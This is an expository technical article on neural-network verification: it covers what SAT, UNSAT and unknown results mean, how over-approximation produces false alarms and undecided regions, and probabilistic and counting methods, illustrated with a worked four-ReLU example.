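# Inconclusive regions and false alarms in neural-network verification: what SAT and UNSAT results can be trusted to mean

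## What a verifier is asked and what it can answer

Neural-network verification tries to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. Testing cannot do this, because each test run covers one input and the sets of interest usually contain infinitely many. A verifier is a program that analyzes the whole set at once, using constraint solvers, computed bounds on the network's outputs, or both. In the best case, it ends with a proof or with an input on which the network violates the requirement. It can also stop with part of the set undecided, or report a violation that exists only in a simplified description of the network. To interpret any of these outcomes correctly, one has to know exactly what the verifier was asked to check.

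### Networks, regions and properties

A feed-forward network is a function. Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of verification methods, write it as a chain of layers, N = fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₁. Layer i takes the vector zᵢ₋₁ from the layer before it and computes

zᵢ = σᵢ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

Here Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, bᵢ is a vector of constants called biases, and σᵢ is the activation function, a nonlinear function that usually acts on each entry separately. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed during verification.

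Much of the verification literature concentrates on one activation function, the rectified linear unit:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A ReLU is active when its input is positive, and outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Since both cases are linear, a network built only from ReLUs and weighted sums is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the output follows one linear formula in each. The final layer normally has no ReLU, so outputs can be negative.

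The user also supplies an input region R and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The property holds if N(x) is in Y for every x in R.

The most studied example is local robustness. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, illustrates it with a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each a grey value between 0 and 1. Let R contain every image whose pixels are all within 0.1 of the original's. The property is that the network labels every image in R a 7, meaning that its output for 7 exceeds its nine other outputs. The property is called local because it covers only the neighbourhood of this one image, so robustness around another handwritten 7 needs a separate proof.

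### Why SAT means "violated"

Many verifiers build on satisfiability solvers, or at least use their terms. A satisfiability solver takes a formula and looks for values of its variables that make it true. The formula is satisfiable (SAT) if such values exist and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) if they don't.

The obvious formula to hand over would be the property itself: if x is in R and y = N(x), then y is in Y. That would be useless. An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false, so any image outside the region satisfies it, and the solver could answer SAT at once whatever the network does. What the user wants to know is whether the implication is true for all values of the variables, which logicians call validity. Albarghouthi's textbook supplies the bridge: a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. The negation of the implication is

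x is in R, and y = N(x), and y is not in Y,

which is simply a description of a violation. So the solver searches for a violation. If it finds one, the answer is SAT and the input it found is the counterexample. If it can show that there is none to find, the answer is UNSAT and the property has a proof.

A query combines a network, an input region and a property. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) writes it as a triple ⟨N, P, Q⟩, where P is the condition on the input and Q is the *negation* of the desired property. The verifier NeuralSAT, presented in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), checks the conjunction of the same three parts. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) now formally defines the meaning of queries in VNN-LIB, a language that many verifiers read. A query is satisfiable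 if some input makes all of its assertions true together, and unsatisfiable otherwise. The rules of the field's annual competition follow the same convention and treat each specification as the definition of a counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

For the handwritten 7, the query consists of 784 pixel ranges, the equations of the network, and nine conditions joined by "or", each stating that the output for one of the other digits is at least the output for 7. A tie counts as a violation because the property requires the output for 7 to be strictly larger. SAT means that some image within 0.1 per pixel of the original meets at least one of these conditions, and UNSAT means that no such image exists.

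| Answer | What it means for the query | What it means for the property |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Some input in the region violates the property | Violated; the input is the counterexample |
| UNSAT | No input in the region violates the property | Holds on the whole region |
| unknown | No conclusion | Open |

Readers often reverse the first two rows because "SAT" sounds like "satisfied", as if the property held. Some papers add to the confusion. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a tool called NNV as using counterexamples to show "that the property is SAT", although a counterexample shows that the property fails. Liu and colleagues make the opposite slip in a caption, where a solver returns a counterexample if the problem is "not satisfied". *CEG4N* (2022), on compressing networks to lower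 numerical precision, writes out the implication and then calls it satisfiable when some input in the region violates it. In each case it helps to check whether the word describes the formula that states the property or the one that states its violation.

"Unknown" can mean that the method finished without a verdict or that it ran out of time or memory. Ladner and colleagues give zero points for a timeout, a runtime error or an explicit "unknown", 10 for a correct SAT or UNSAT, and −150 for an incorrect result. A tool therefore needs fifteen correct answers to make up for one wrong one, which is a good reason to return "unknown" when a result is in doubt.

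### Exact encodings and over-approximations

The middle part of the query, y = N(x), requires a mathematical description of the network for the verifier to reason about. This is the formal model. For a ReLU network the model can be exact. Albarghouthi encodes a single ReLU as two conditional statements:

- if the input is greater than 0, the output equals the input;
- if the input is at most 0, the output is 0.

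Joined to the linear equations for the weights and biases, these statements give a formula whose solutions match the network's input-output pairs one for one, provided that the network calculates with real numbers. (Running programs round, which is a separate difficulty.)

Exact verification is computationally hard because each ReLU can be either active or inactive, so k of them allow up to 2ᵏ combinations. Deciding formulas that encode these choices is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Albarghouthi identifies these choices as the main obstacle, since without them the problem takes only polynomial time.

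The usual way to save effort is to use a model that also allows outputs the network cannot produce. For example, the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is an S-shaped activation function that no finite set of linear pieces reproduces exactly, so Albarghouthi covers its curve with boxes. For z between 0 and 1, the formula requires only that the output lie between 0.5 and 0.73. At z = 0.5 the true value is about 0.62, but the model also allows 0.55 or 0.7. Using more and narrower boxes reduces this excess but never eliminates it.

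Some tools offer both kinds of model. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier that can pass its constraints to an external optimisation program. When it does, it can encode ReLUs and other piecewise-linear functions either exactly or as a convex relaxation (a looser set of constraints that is easier to optimise over), but it can encode other nonlinear functions only as a relaxation.

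All of these generous models fit one definition. Let M assign to each input x a *set* M(x) of outputs that the model allows. Then M over-approximates N on R if

N(x) ∈ M(x) for every x in R.

An exact model is the special case in which M(x) contains only N(x). Interval analysis is at the crude end. It passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer to get a single range of outputs, so M(x) is the same interval for every x in R. Elboher and colleagues merge neurons to build a smaller network N̄ whose output is never below the original's. N̄(x) need not equal N(x) anywhere, but the set of all numbers up to N̄(x) always contains N(x). That is enough when a violation means that the output exceeds a threshold c, because if N̄ stays at or below c throughout the region, so does N.

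By this definition, UNSAT for the model implies UNSAT for the network. N(x) is always one of the outputs in M(x), so if no x in R has a violating output in M(x), the network has no violation in R either. SAT for the model does not imply SAT for the network, because the violating output may be one that the model allows but the network never produces.

### Sound and complete

Liu and colleagues define soundness and completeness for verifiers that return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A verifier is *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". It is *complete* if it never returns "unknown" and the property is violated whenever the verifier returns "violated". They add termination, which means the verifier always stops after finitely many steps. A verifier with all three qualities answers every query correctly.

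Soundness in this sense restricts only the verdict "holds". A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound, and so would one that always returned "violated", though each would fail a different one of the two conditions for completeness. Liu and colleagues call all the methods in their survey sound, which guarantees that a "holds" verdict is correct but not that a "violated" verdict is. They give the example of a method that overestimates the set of possible outputs, finds that this larger set extends outside Y, and returns "violated" although the true set lies inside Y.

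Their introduction also defines completeness more loosely, requiring only that the algorithm report that a property holds whenever it does. Under that wording, a complete verifier could answer "unknown" on a violated property, which the full definition rules out.

Albarghouthi applies the same two terms to encodings. A sound encoding includes every behaviour of the network and a complete one adds no others, so an over-approximation is sound but in general incomplete. The two uses are consistent because a proof carries over to the network when the encoding is sound, and a counterexample carries over when it is complete.

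### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with one input, four ReLUs and one output is enough to show all of this at work. The input x ranges over R = [−1, 1], and

- a = ReLU(x)
- b = ReLU(−x)
- c = ReLU(x − 0.5)
- d = ReLU(−x − 0.5)
- y = a + b − 2c − 2d.

The hidden layer has weights 1, −1, 1, −1 and biases 0, 0, −0.5, −0.5. The output layer has weights 1, 1, −2, −2, no bias and no ReLU.

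| x | a | b | c | d | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At most one of a and b is nonzero, and a + b = |x|. Similarly, c + d = ReLU(|x| − 0.5). Hence y = |x| when |x| is at most 0.5, and y = 1 − |x| on the rest of the region. The graph peaks at 0.5 when x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, and falls to zero at x = 0 and at both ends of the region. The true range of y on the region is therefore [0, 0.5].

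Four ReLUs allow sixteen combinations of active and inactive units, but only five occur in this network. As x increases from −1, the active units are b and d up to −0.5, b alone up to 0, a alone up to 0.5, and then a and c. At x = 0 itself, no unit is active. The other combinations would require x to meet contradictory conditions. For example, a and b are never active together because x cannot be both positive and negative. An exact model excludes these combinations, but an over-approximation may include them and so allow values of y that the network cannot reach.

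Two properties are worth testing on it.

**P1: y is at most 0.75 for every x in [−1, 1].** This is true, since the peaks of y are 0.25 below this bound. The query is whether some x in the region gives y > 0.75, and the correct answer is UNSAT.

**P2: y is at most 0.4 for every x in [−1, 1].** This is false. The verifier searches for an x with y > 0.4, and the correct answer is SAT, with x = 0.5 as one counterexample. The violations fill the two open intervals where 0.4 < |x| < 0.6. When |x| is exactly 0.4 or 0.6, y equals 0.4, which P2 permits.

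The two intervals together make up a fifth of the region, so a few random tests would probably show that P2 fails, but no number of tests would prove P1.

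## Two different ways to be incomplete

Under Liu and colleagues' full definition, a complete verifier never returns "unknown", and it returns "violated" only when the property really is violated. A verifier that fails either requirement is called "incomplete", but the two failures affect the user differently. If the verifier returns "unknown", it leaves a region unverified, where the network may or may not misbehave. If it returns "violated" when the property actually holds, the result is a false positive, and the user gets a definite answer that is wrong.

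The small network from the previous section shows that a verifier can be incomplete in one way without the other. Property P1 (y is at most 0.75 on [−1, 1]) is true. A verifier might return "unknown" for P1, which leaves the property undecided but raises no false alarm, or "violated", which decides the property but is a false alarm. Neither answer makes the verifier unsound.

### One failed proof, two possible answers

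The same calculation can lead to either an inconclusive result or a false alarm. In the small network, a and b each lie between 0 and 1 on [−1, 1], while c and d each lie between 0 and 0.5. Interval analysis ignores that all four depend on the same x, so it lets y = a + b − 2c − 2d range from 0 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 up to 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 2. Proving P1 requires an upper bound of 0.75 or less, so these bounds can't prove it. They don't disprove it either, and whoever wrote the tool has to choose whether it reports "unknown" or a violation.

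Implementations return different results when they cannot prove that a property holds. The survey by Liu and colleagues comes with short teaching implementations of many methods, which sometimes differ from the original tools. Two of these methods, Ai2 and MaxSens, compute a set that contains every possible output. They return "holds" if that set lies inside the acceptable set Y and "violated" otherwise. Certify, a method for networks with one hidden layer, computes an upper bound on how far the output can exceed its limit, and also returns "violated" if the bound is too weak. ConvDual computes a similar bound from a relaxation of the ReLUs, but it returns "unknown" in that case and never returns "violated". Duality, another bounding method, returns "violated" when the bound is too weak and "unknown" when the optimisation program that computes the bound fails to reach an optimum.

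Ai2 uses the same final check as ExactReach, a method that computes the output set of a ReLU network without approximation. In ExactReach, the check is correct whether or not it returns "violated", because any point of the exact output set that lies outside Y is an output that the network produces. In Ai2, the same check can return "violated" when the property holds.

An "unknown" result gives the user a reason to allow more time or try a more precise method, while "violated" gives them a reason to retrain or abandon the network, which would be unnecessary for P1. The annual competition's scoring rules would penalise "violated" on P1 but not "unknown".

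These implementations of Ai2, MaxSens, Duality and Certify don't supply an input that the user could run through the network to check the alarm. Ai2 and MaxSens return the computed output set along with the verdict, while Duality and Certify return only the verdict.

A user who knows the convention can read every such "violated" as "not proved". This loses no information, because the answer was based only on a failed proof. The tool then breaks the no-unknown clause instead of the true-alarm clause, and it proves the same properties as before. The share of queries a tool "decides" is therefore a poor measure of its strength, since a tool that returns "violated" by default decides every query, however crude its bounds.

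Some tools run the network before they report a violation. ReluVal computes bounds over a box of inputs and, if these prove nothing, runs the network on the box's midpoint. It returns "violated" if that output is unacceptable. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats, and it returns "unknown" if it reaches its limit on rounds.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement*, work through an example with their own tool, LayerSAR. Their network has two inputs, here called u and v, both between 0 and 1. Its output is

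s = −ReLU(ReLU(3u − 2v) + 1),

and the property is that s is at most 0. The inner ReLU is never negative, so s never rises above −1 and the property holds comfortably. LayerSAR's relaxation, however, gives the upper bound −3u + 2v − 1, which reaches 1 at u = 0, v = 1. A solver looks for an input where this bound is positive, and LayerSAR then runs the network on that input. At (0, 1), for instance, the true output is −1. Since the candidate is not a real violation, this pass of the analysis returns "unknown". Under Ai2's convention the same bound would have produced "violated". LayerSAR goes on to split the problem by the sign of 3u − 2v, and that one split is enough to prove the property.

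| Kind of verifier | Never returns "unknown"? | "Violated" always right? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model, run to the end | Yes | Yes | ExactReach |
| Exact model, stopped by a time limit | No | Yes | ExactReach with a time limit |
| Over-approximation; a failed proof gives "unknown" | No | Yes, because it never returns "violated" | ConvDual |
| Over-approximation; a failed proof gives "violated" | Yes | No | Ai2, MaxSens, Certify |
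| Over-approximation; a failed proof gives "violated" and a failed optimisation gives "unknown" | No | No | Duality |
| Over-approximation; "violated" only for a confirmed violation | No | Yes | ReluVal, a single pass of LayerSAR |

### Why a proof carries over and an alarm does not

An UNSAT answer for an over-approximation carries over to the network and a SAT answer does not, and the premises show exactly where the two arguments part. With M(x) again the set of outputs that the model allows at x, the argument behind an UNSAT answer is:

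1. For every x in R, N(x) is one of the outputs in M(x).
2. For every x in R, every output in M(x) is acceptable.
3. Therefore, for every x in R, N(x) is acceptable.

This argument is valid however coarse M is, although a coarse M makes premise 2 harder to establish.

The corresponding argument for a SAT answer would be:

1. For every x in R, N(x) is one of the outputs in M(x).
2. For some x in R, M(x) contains an unacceptable output.
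3. Therefore N(x) is unacceptable at that x.

This is invalid because the premises don't imply that the unacceptable output in M(x) is N(x). The interval model of the small network allows every y from −2 to 2 at every x, and P2 requires y to be at most 0.4. Both premises are true at x = 0.5 and at x = 0, since the model allows y = 2 at each. But N(0.5) = 0.5, which violates P2, and N(0) = 0, which satisfies it. The premises also don't imply the weaker conclusion that the network violates the property somewhere in the region. With P1 in place of P2, both premises remain true and there is no violation anywhere.

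A stronger second premise would make the argument valid. If *every* output in M(x) is unacceptable, then N(x) must be too, and the model alone is enough to prove a violation. Liu and colleagues include this rule in their description of ReluVal, which may return "violated" when the computed output set and Y have no point in common. The rule seldom applies to a wide region, but it can apply to a narrow one. For x between 0.48 and 0.5, the small network has b = c = d = 0, so interval analysis gives y between 0.48 and 0.5. All of these values exceed 0.4, which proves, without running the network on any input, that P2 fails.

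Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *UR4NNV*, call the ordinary case the "unknown dilemma". The over-approximated output set extends beyond Y, and the user cannot tell whether the network's true outputs or the approximation error is responsible. Their response is to approximate from the other side. An *under-approximation* is a set of outputs all of which the network really produces, though it may produce others. An unacceptable output in such a set is a real violation. If every output in it is acceptable, the property may still fail on outputs that the set leaves out. Running the network on one input is the smallest case: it yields a single real output, which can refute a property but not prove it. (Anyone comparing results should note that Liang and colleagues use SAT for "holds" and UNSAT for "violated", the reverse of the usual convention.)

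Their tool, also called UR4NNV, repeatedly explores randomly chosen parts of the output set. If it finds no violation within its limit of rounds, it tests a random sample of inputs. If these also pass, it reports that the property holds with a certain "confidence level", which is the share of sampled outputs that lie in the convex hull of the explored parts (the smallest convex set that contains those parts). Even a level of 100% is not a proof, because there could be a violation that neither the exploration nor the sample reached.

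### Undecided without any approximation

An exact solver can leave a query undecided even though it uses no over-approximation. Suppose one works through the small network's activation patterns from left to right and runs out of time at x = 0. It has proved P1 on [−1, 0] but has no result for the rest of the input range. Its model contains no spurious violations, so the query is undecided only because the solver ran out of time.

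Such timeouts are common. Liang and colleagues write that exact methods can take hours or days even on small networks. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), who survey 39 verification methods in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, observe that developers usually give up soundness, completeness, or termination in a reasonable time. They report that early methods often gave up termination, and later ones commonly gave up completeness to handle larger networks. Liu and colleagues define termination as finishing in a finite number of steps, but that number can still be far too large. "Complete" therefore describes what an algorithm would return with unlimited time, and a run under a time limit may well end in "unknown".

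A program also has to handle that outcome. NSVerify encodes a ReLU network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The encoding is exact as long as one constant in it is large enough. The teaching implementation by Liu and colleagues returns "violated" if the solver reports an optimal solution and "holds" in every other case, with no branch for "unknown". If someone added a time limit to this code as printed, a timeout would make it return "holds" without a proof. The code would then be unsound, although it would still never return "unknown".

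### A wrong counterexample to a false property

P2 is false, and the interval bound of 2 exceeds its limit of 0.4 as well. A tool with Ai2's convention would therefore return "violated", this time correctly. If the tool also returns an input as evidence, it could be any input, such as x = 0, because the interval model allows y = 2 everywhere. Replay (running the network itself on that input) gives y = 0, which P2 permits, so the counterexample is spurious even though the verdict is correct.

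The tool could return the same verdict for P1, with the same x = 0. Replay would again give y = 0, but this time the verdict would also be wrong, because P1 holds. A failed replay therefore shows that the input is not a violation, but not whether the property holds. Someone who dismissed the report on P2 as a false alarm would accept a network that breaks the limit on a fifth of its input region.

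"Spurious counterexample" and "false positive" therefore need separate definitions, the first for an input and the second for a verdict. Counting failed replays can overstate the number of false positives, because a replay can fail even when the property really is false.

The true-alarm clause covers only the verdict, so a tool could satisfy it by returning "violated" only for false properties, even if every input it attached were spurious. Liu and colleagues separately require, in their list of result types, that a counterexample be an input in the region whose actual output lies outside Y. A tool can therefore be complete by their definition and still return inputs that are not counterexamples.

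### Other definitions of completeness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), a paper on verifying deployed networks, defines completeness by a single condition, that the verifier returns "true" for every true property. The introduction to the survey by Liu and colleagues uses the same looser wording.

A verifier that returns "holds" for every true property satisfies the true-alarm clause, because it never returns "violated" for a true property. It satisfies the no-unknown clause only in part, because it can still return "unknown" for a false property. The two definitions disagree only on this behaviour. A tool that proved P1 and every other true property, but returned "unknown" for P2 and every other false one, would be complete under Szász and colleagues' definition and incomplete under the two-clause definition.

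If a tool always proves true properties, then "unknown" can only mean that the property is false, and the user can read it as "violated", though without a counterexample. Real tools rarely allow this inference, because time limits and loose bounds also lead them to return "unknown" on true properties.

Neither definition guarantees much without soundness, and a program that always returned "holds" would satisfy both. Szász and colleagues give a more realistic example, a heuristic search for adversarial inputs that returns "true" when it finds none. If a property is true, there is no violation to find, so the search always returns "true". It also meets the two-clause definition, since it never returns "unknown" and raises an alarm only when it has found a real violation. But it is not sound, because it can miss violations.

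Meng and colleagues also define a complete method as one that can prove every true statement, and then describe complete verification as preventing false alarms. The two descriptions agree if a verifier can only accept or reject, because failing to prove a true property then means rejecting it. They differ if the verifier can also answer "unknown". ConvDual, for example, never raises a false alarm but leaves some true properties unproved.

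The same survey uses the word "positive" inconsistently. Early on, Meng and colleagues call an output positive when the property is satisfied, which makes a spurious counterexample a "false negative". When they discuss soundness, they call a false alarm a "false positive" and a missed violation a "false negative", so a positive is an alarm. In the same passage, however, they call a safe case that the verifier accepts a "true positive" and a violation that it catches a "true negative", so a positive is again a verified property. A claim that a verifier has "no false negatives" can therefore mean either that it misses no violations or that it raises no false alarms.

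## Input regions left undecided

When a verifier returns "unknown", some part of the input region has neither a proof nor a confirmed counterexample. The result alone doesn't show how large this unverified region is. In the small network, an "unknown" for P1 could come from a run that proved P1 everywhere except in a thin strip, or from one that proved nothing. The size and position of the unverified region depend on why the verifier stopped.

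### Why verifiers stop early

Verifiers usually leave a region undecided because they run out of time, since exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that divides the region can also run out of memory, because it has to store the pieces. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that had collected 4,929 boxes on an aerospace control benchmark when it hit memory problems, before it reached its target.

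Some queries can't be run because the tool doesn't support an operation in them. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out that off-the-shelf verifiers accept only linear conditions, but safety conditions for a moving vehicle usually involve polynomials (braking distance, for instance, grows with the square of speed). Unless someone reformulates the unsupported query, the whole region remains undecided.

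A verifier can also finish its search and leave parts of the input region undecided. Methods that divide the region usually set a minimum piece size, because the dividing could otherwise go on forever. If the bounds on a piece of that size are still too loose, the piece stays undecided. Tighter bounds would settle some of these pieces, but not those that contain both acceptable and violating inputs, because such a piece can't be classified as entirely safe or entirely violating.

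### Input splitting, step by step

Input splitting replaces one hard query with several easier ones over smaller ranges. In its simplest form it works through a list of pieces, which at first holds only the whole region R:

1. Take a piece from the list and compute bounds on the output over that piece.
2. If every output within the bounds is acceptable, record the piece as proved.
3. If every output within the bounds is unacceptable, record the piece as violating throughout.
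4. Otherwise, cut the piece in half and put both halves on the list.

The procedure ends when the list is empty, when the pieces reach the minimum size, or when time runs out. The unverified region is whatever the procedure has not recorded by then.

With interval bounds, the procedure cannot prove P1 (y is at most 0.75) on the whole range [−1, 1], because the upper bound there is 2, so it cuts the range at zero. The network gives the same output for x and −x, so it is enough to follow the positive half. On [0, 1], b and d are zero, a is at most 1 and c is at least 0, so the upper bound on y = a − 2c is 1, which is still above 0.75.

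The next cut gives pieces of width 0.5. On [0, 0.5], c is also zero, so y is at most 0.5 and P1 holds. On [0.5, 1], a can reach 1 and c can be as low as 0, so the bound is again 1 and half of the domain remains undecided. One more cut proves P1 on that half. On [0.5, 0.75], the bound is 0.75, the largest value P1 allows. On [0.75, 1], c is at least 0.25, so the bound drops to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The bounds improve because the error shrinks with the piece. On a piece [l, u] between 0.5 and 1, interval analysis combines the largest a, which is u, with the smallest c, which is l − 0.5, although no single x produces both. The resulting upper bound is

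u − 2(l − 0.5) = (1 − l) + (u − l).

The first term is the true maximum of y on the piece, and the second is the piece's width. Halving the piece therefore halves the error.

P2 (y is at most 0.4) takes longer to map because the network violates it on part of the region. The procedure can record a piece as proved only if its upper bound on y is at most 0.4, and as violating only if its lower bound is above 0.4.

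| Width of pieces | Proved to satisfy P2 | Proved to violate P2 | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| 0.125 | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 0.0625 | 68.75% | 6.25% | 25% |
| 0.03125 | 71.875% | 15.625% | 12.5% |

At width 0.0625, the pieces between 0.375 and 0.6875 look like this:

| Piece | Interval bounds on y | True range of y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.375, 0.4375] | 0.375 to 0.4375 | 0.375 to 0.4375 | Undecided |
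| [0.4375, 0.5] | 0.4375 to 0.5 | 0.4375 to 0.5 | Violating |
| [0.5, 0.5625] | 0.375 to 0.5625 | 0.4375 to 0.5 | Undecided |
| [0.5625, 0.625] | 0.3125 to 0.5 | 0.375 to 0.4375 | Undecided |
| [0.625, 0.6875] | 0.25 to 0.4375 | 0.3125 to 0.375 | Undecided |

Two of the four undecided pieces contain both inputs that violate P2 and inputs that satisfy it, because the violations begin at x = 0.4 and end at x = 0.6. The other two are undecided only because the bounds are loose. Every input in [0.5, 0.5625] violates P2, and every input in [0.625, 0.6875] satisfies it. Further halving would settle these two, but it never cuts exactly at 0.4 or 0.6, so some mixed piece always remains.

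Answering the query takes much less work than drawing this map. ReluVal runs the network on the midpoint of each box it can't settle. It would find a violation of P2 after the first cut, because the midpoint of [0, 1] is 0.5 and the output there is 0.5. One confirmed violation is enough for SAT, so most verifiers stop there and leave the rest of the region unexplored.

The number of boxes that splitting produces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving each of d input ranges once turns one box into 2ᵈ boxes. Reaching width 0.0625 took 32 pieces with one input; with five inputs, a uniform grid of the same fineness would need 32⁵, or about 34 million. Such a grid is infeasible for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Many tools therefore split on whether a neuron is active instead of on input ranges, although the resulting pieces are harder to describe in terms of the inputs.

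### Reading a partial result

A proof on a decided piece is just as valid when other pieces of the region remain undecided. After the width-0.5 step for P1, the verifier has proved that y is at most 0.75 whenever |x| is at most 0.5.

A partial result also bounds the share of the region that violates the property. This share is at least the part proved to violate it and at most that part plus everything undecided. For P2, where the true share is 20%, the bounds are 6.25% and 31.25% at width 0.0625, and about 15.6% and 28.1% at width 0.03125.

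However, the partial result does not show whether a particular undecided input violates P2. For example, x = 0.52 and x = 0.65 both fall in undecided pieces at width 0.0625. The network outputs 0.48 for the first, which violates P2, and 0.35 for the second, which does not.

The violation rate in the decided part is also an unreliable estimate of the rate in the undecided part. At width 0.0625, one twelfth of the decided volume violates P2 (6.25% out of 75%), but 55% of the undecided volume does. The decided pieces are a biased sample because they were the easy ones to settle, mostly far from the threshold, while violations and near-violations are concentrated in the undecided pieces.

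Many verifiers discard all of this. The main loop in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) keeps a list of unsettled subproblems and returns "Unknown" if any remain when time runs out. This answer is correct, since even one remaining subproblem could contain a violation. But for P1 at width 0.5, it omits that half the region is proved, and which half, so a second run with a different tool would have to start from scratch instead of working only on the two undecided pieces.

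### Volume is not probability

All the percentages so far are fractions of the input range's volume. They equal the probability of encountering a violation only if every input in the range is equally likely, which is rarely true in operation.

Suppose the small network's inputs in practice follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. Values with |x| between 0.4 and 0.6 make up 20% of the range but then occur about 4.3% of the time. If the inputs instead cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 95% of them violate P2, even though the network and the map are unchanged.

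One can use a map with any distribution by adding up the probabilities of its pieces instead of their widths. With the first distribution, the pieces that are undecided at width 0.0625 have a total probability of about 4.4%, although they make up 25% of the volume. The probability of a violation then lies between about 1.6% and 6.0%.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, build a verifier on this idea for normally distributed inputs. It keeps three lists of boxes (safe, unsafe and unknown) and works next on the unknown box with the highest probability. It splits that box with a regression tree, a model that makes a series of cuts along single inputs, rather than halving it. The tree is fitted to points sampled near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs. The verifier then computes output bounds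 for the resulting boxes and uses them to sort the boxes into the three lists. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of safe behaviour, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. Sampling affects only where the cuts go, so both bounds are certain as long as the assumed distribution is right.

Li and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark of 45 five-input networks for aircraft collision avoidance. On the nine networks they report, between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability stayed undecided, while simply halving the longest side timed out after two hours on all nine. A rocket-landing controller with nine inputs was much harder, and in one configuration about 65% of the probability stayed undecided.

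The undecided regions tend to be scattered across many small boxes. In a further test on versions of the ACAS Xu networks with a different activation function, Li and colleagues stopped once no unknown box had a probability above 0.00001. One network was still 7.75% undecided, so at least 7,750 boxes must have remained.

### Counting violations

Some methods aim to measure the violating part of the region directly. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, define the violation rate as the number of violating inputs divided by the number of inputs in the region. This requires a finite set of inputs, so they assume that each input variable takes only values on a fine grid. The grid affects the rate slightly. If x in the small network moves in steps of 0.01, 38 of its 201 values violate P2, which gives a rate of 18.9% instead of 20%.

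The exact method runs two queries on each piece with an ordinary verifier. The first checks whether any input in the piece violates the property. If the result is UNSAT, the piece contains no violations. The second checks whether any input satisfies the property. If that result is UNSAT, the whole piece counts as violating. If both results are SAT, the piece is mixed and the method cuts it in half. In one two-input example, the method counts violations at 8,951 of the 10,201 points on a 101 by 101 grid, a rate of 87.7%. The verifier has to be complete, because an incomplete one can inflate the count.

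Counting violations is at least as hard as answering the original query, since the count also shows whether any exist. Marzari and colleagues prove that it is #P-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for counting problems. In their tests, counting took more than three hours for each network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. It did not finish within 24 hours for networks with five or ten inputs, or for ACAS Xu.

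CountingProVe estimates the number of violations in an input region. It finds some violations by sampling, cuts the region so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly. After s cuts, any given violation has survived with probability 1 in 2ˢ, so multiplying the count by 2ˢ gives an estimate that is right on average, however uneven the cuts were. The algorithm then divides this estimate by 2^β. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, implies that the result is too high with probability at most 2^−β. Taking the smallest result of t independent runs reduces this to 2^−βt, because all t would have to be too high.

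With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the lower bound on the violations fails with probability at most 1 in 128. Counting the acceptable inputs in the same way gives an upper bound. For one ACAS Xu network, the interval ran from 2.35% to 5.22% after four hours. The paper claims 99% confidence for the whole interval, but its argument supports that figure only for each bound separately. Because either bound can fail, the confidence that both hold is about 98.4%.

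### Listing the regions

A violation rate does not show where the violations are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) addresses the harder problem of listing the safe regions. Its method, ε-ProVe, resembles input splitting but uses samples instead of computed bounds. It runs the network on 3,500 random inputs from a box. If all the outputs satisfy the property, it lists the box as safe; if all violate it, it lists the box as unsafe; otherwise it splits the box. It leaves out any box still undecided at the minimum size.

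"Safe" has a weaker meaning here than elsewhere in verification. If a fraction p of a box violates the property, n random inputs all miss the violations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.5% and n = 3,500, this is about 2 in 100 million, small enough that Marzari and colleagues can guarantee with 99.9% confidence, even across thousands of boxes, that at most 0.5% of each box listed as safe violates the property. If 0.02% of a box violates the property, the method still has about an even chance of listing it as safe.

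In exchange, the method is much faster than exact counting. On a two-input network, it took 0.4 seconds to list safe regions covering 78.5% of the input range, while exact counting took 234 minutes to find that 79.1% was safe.

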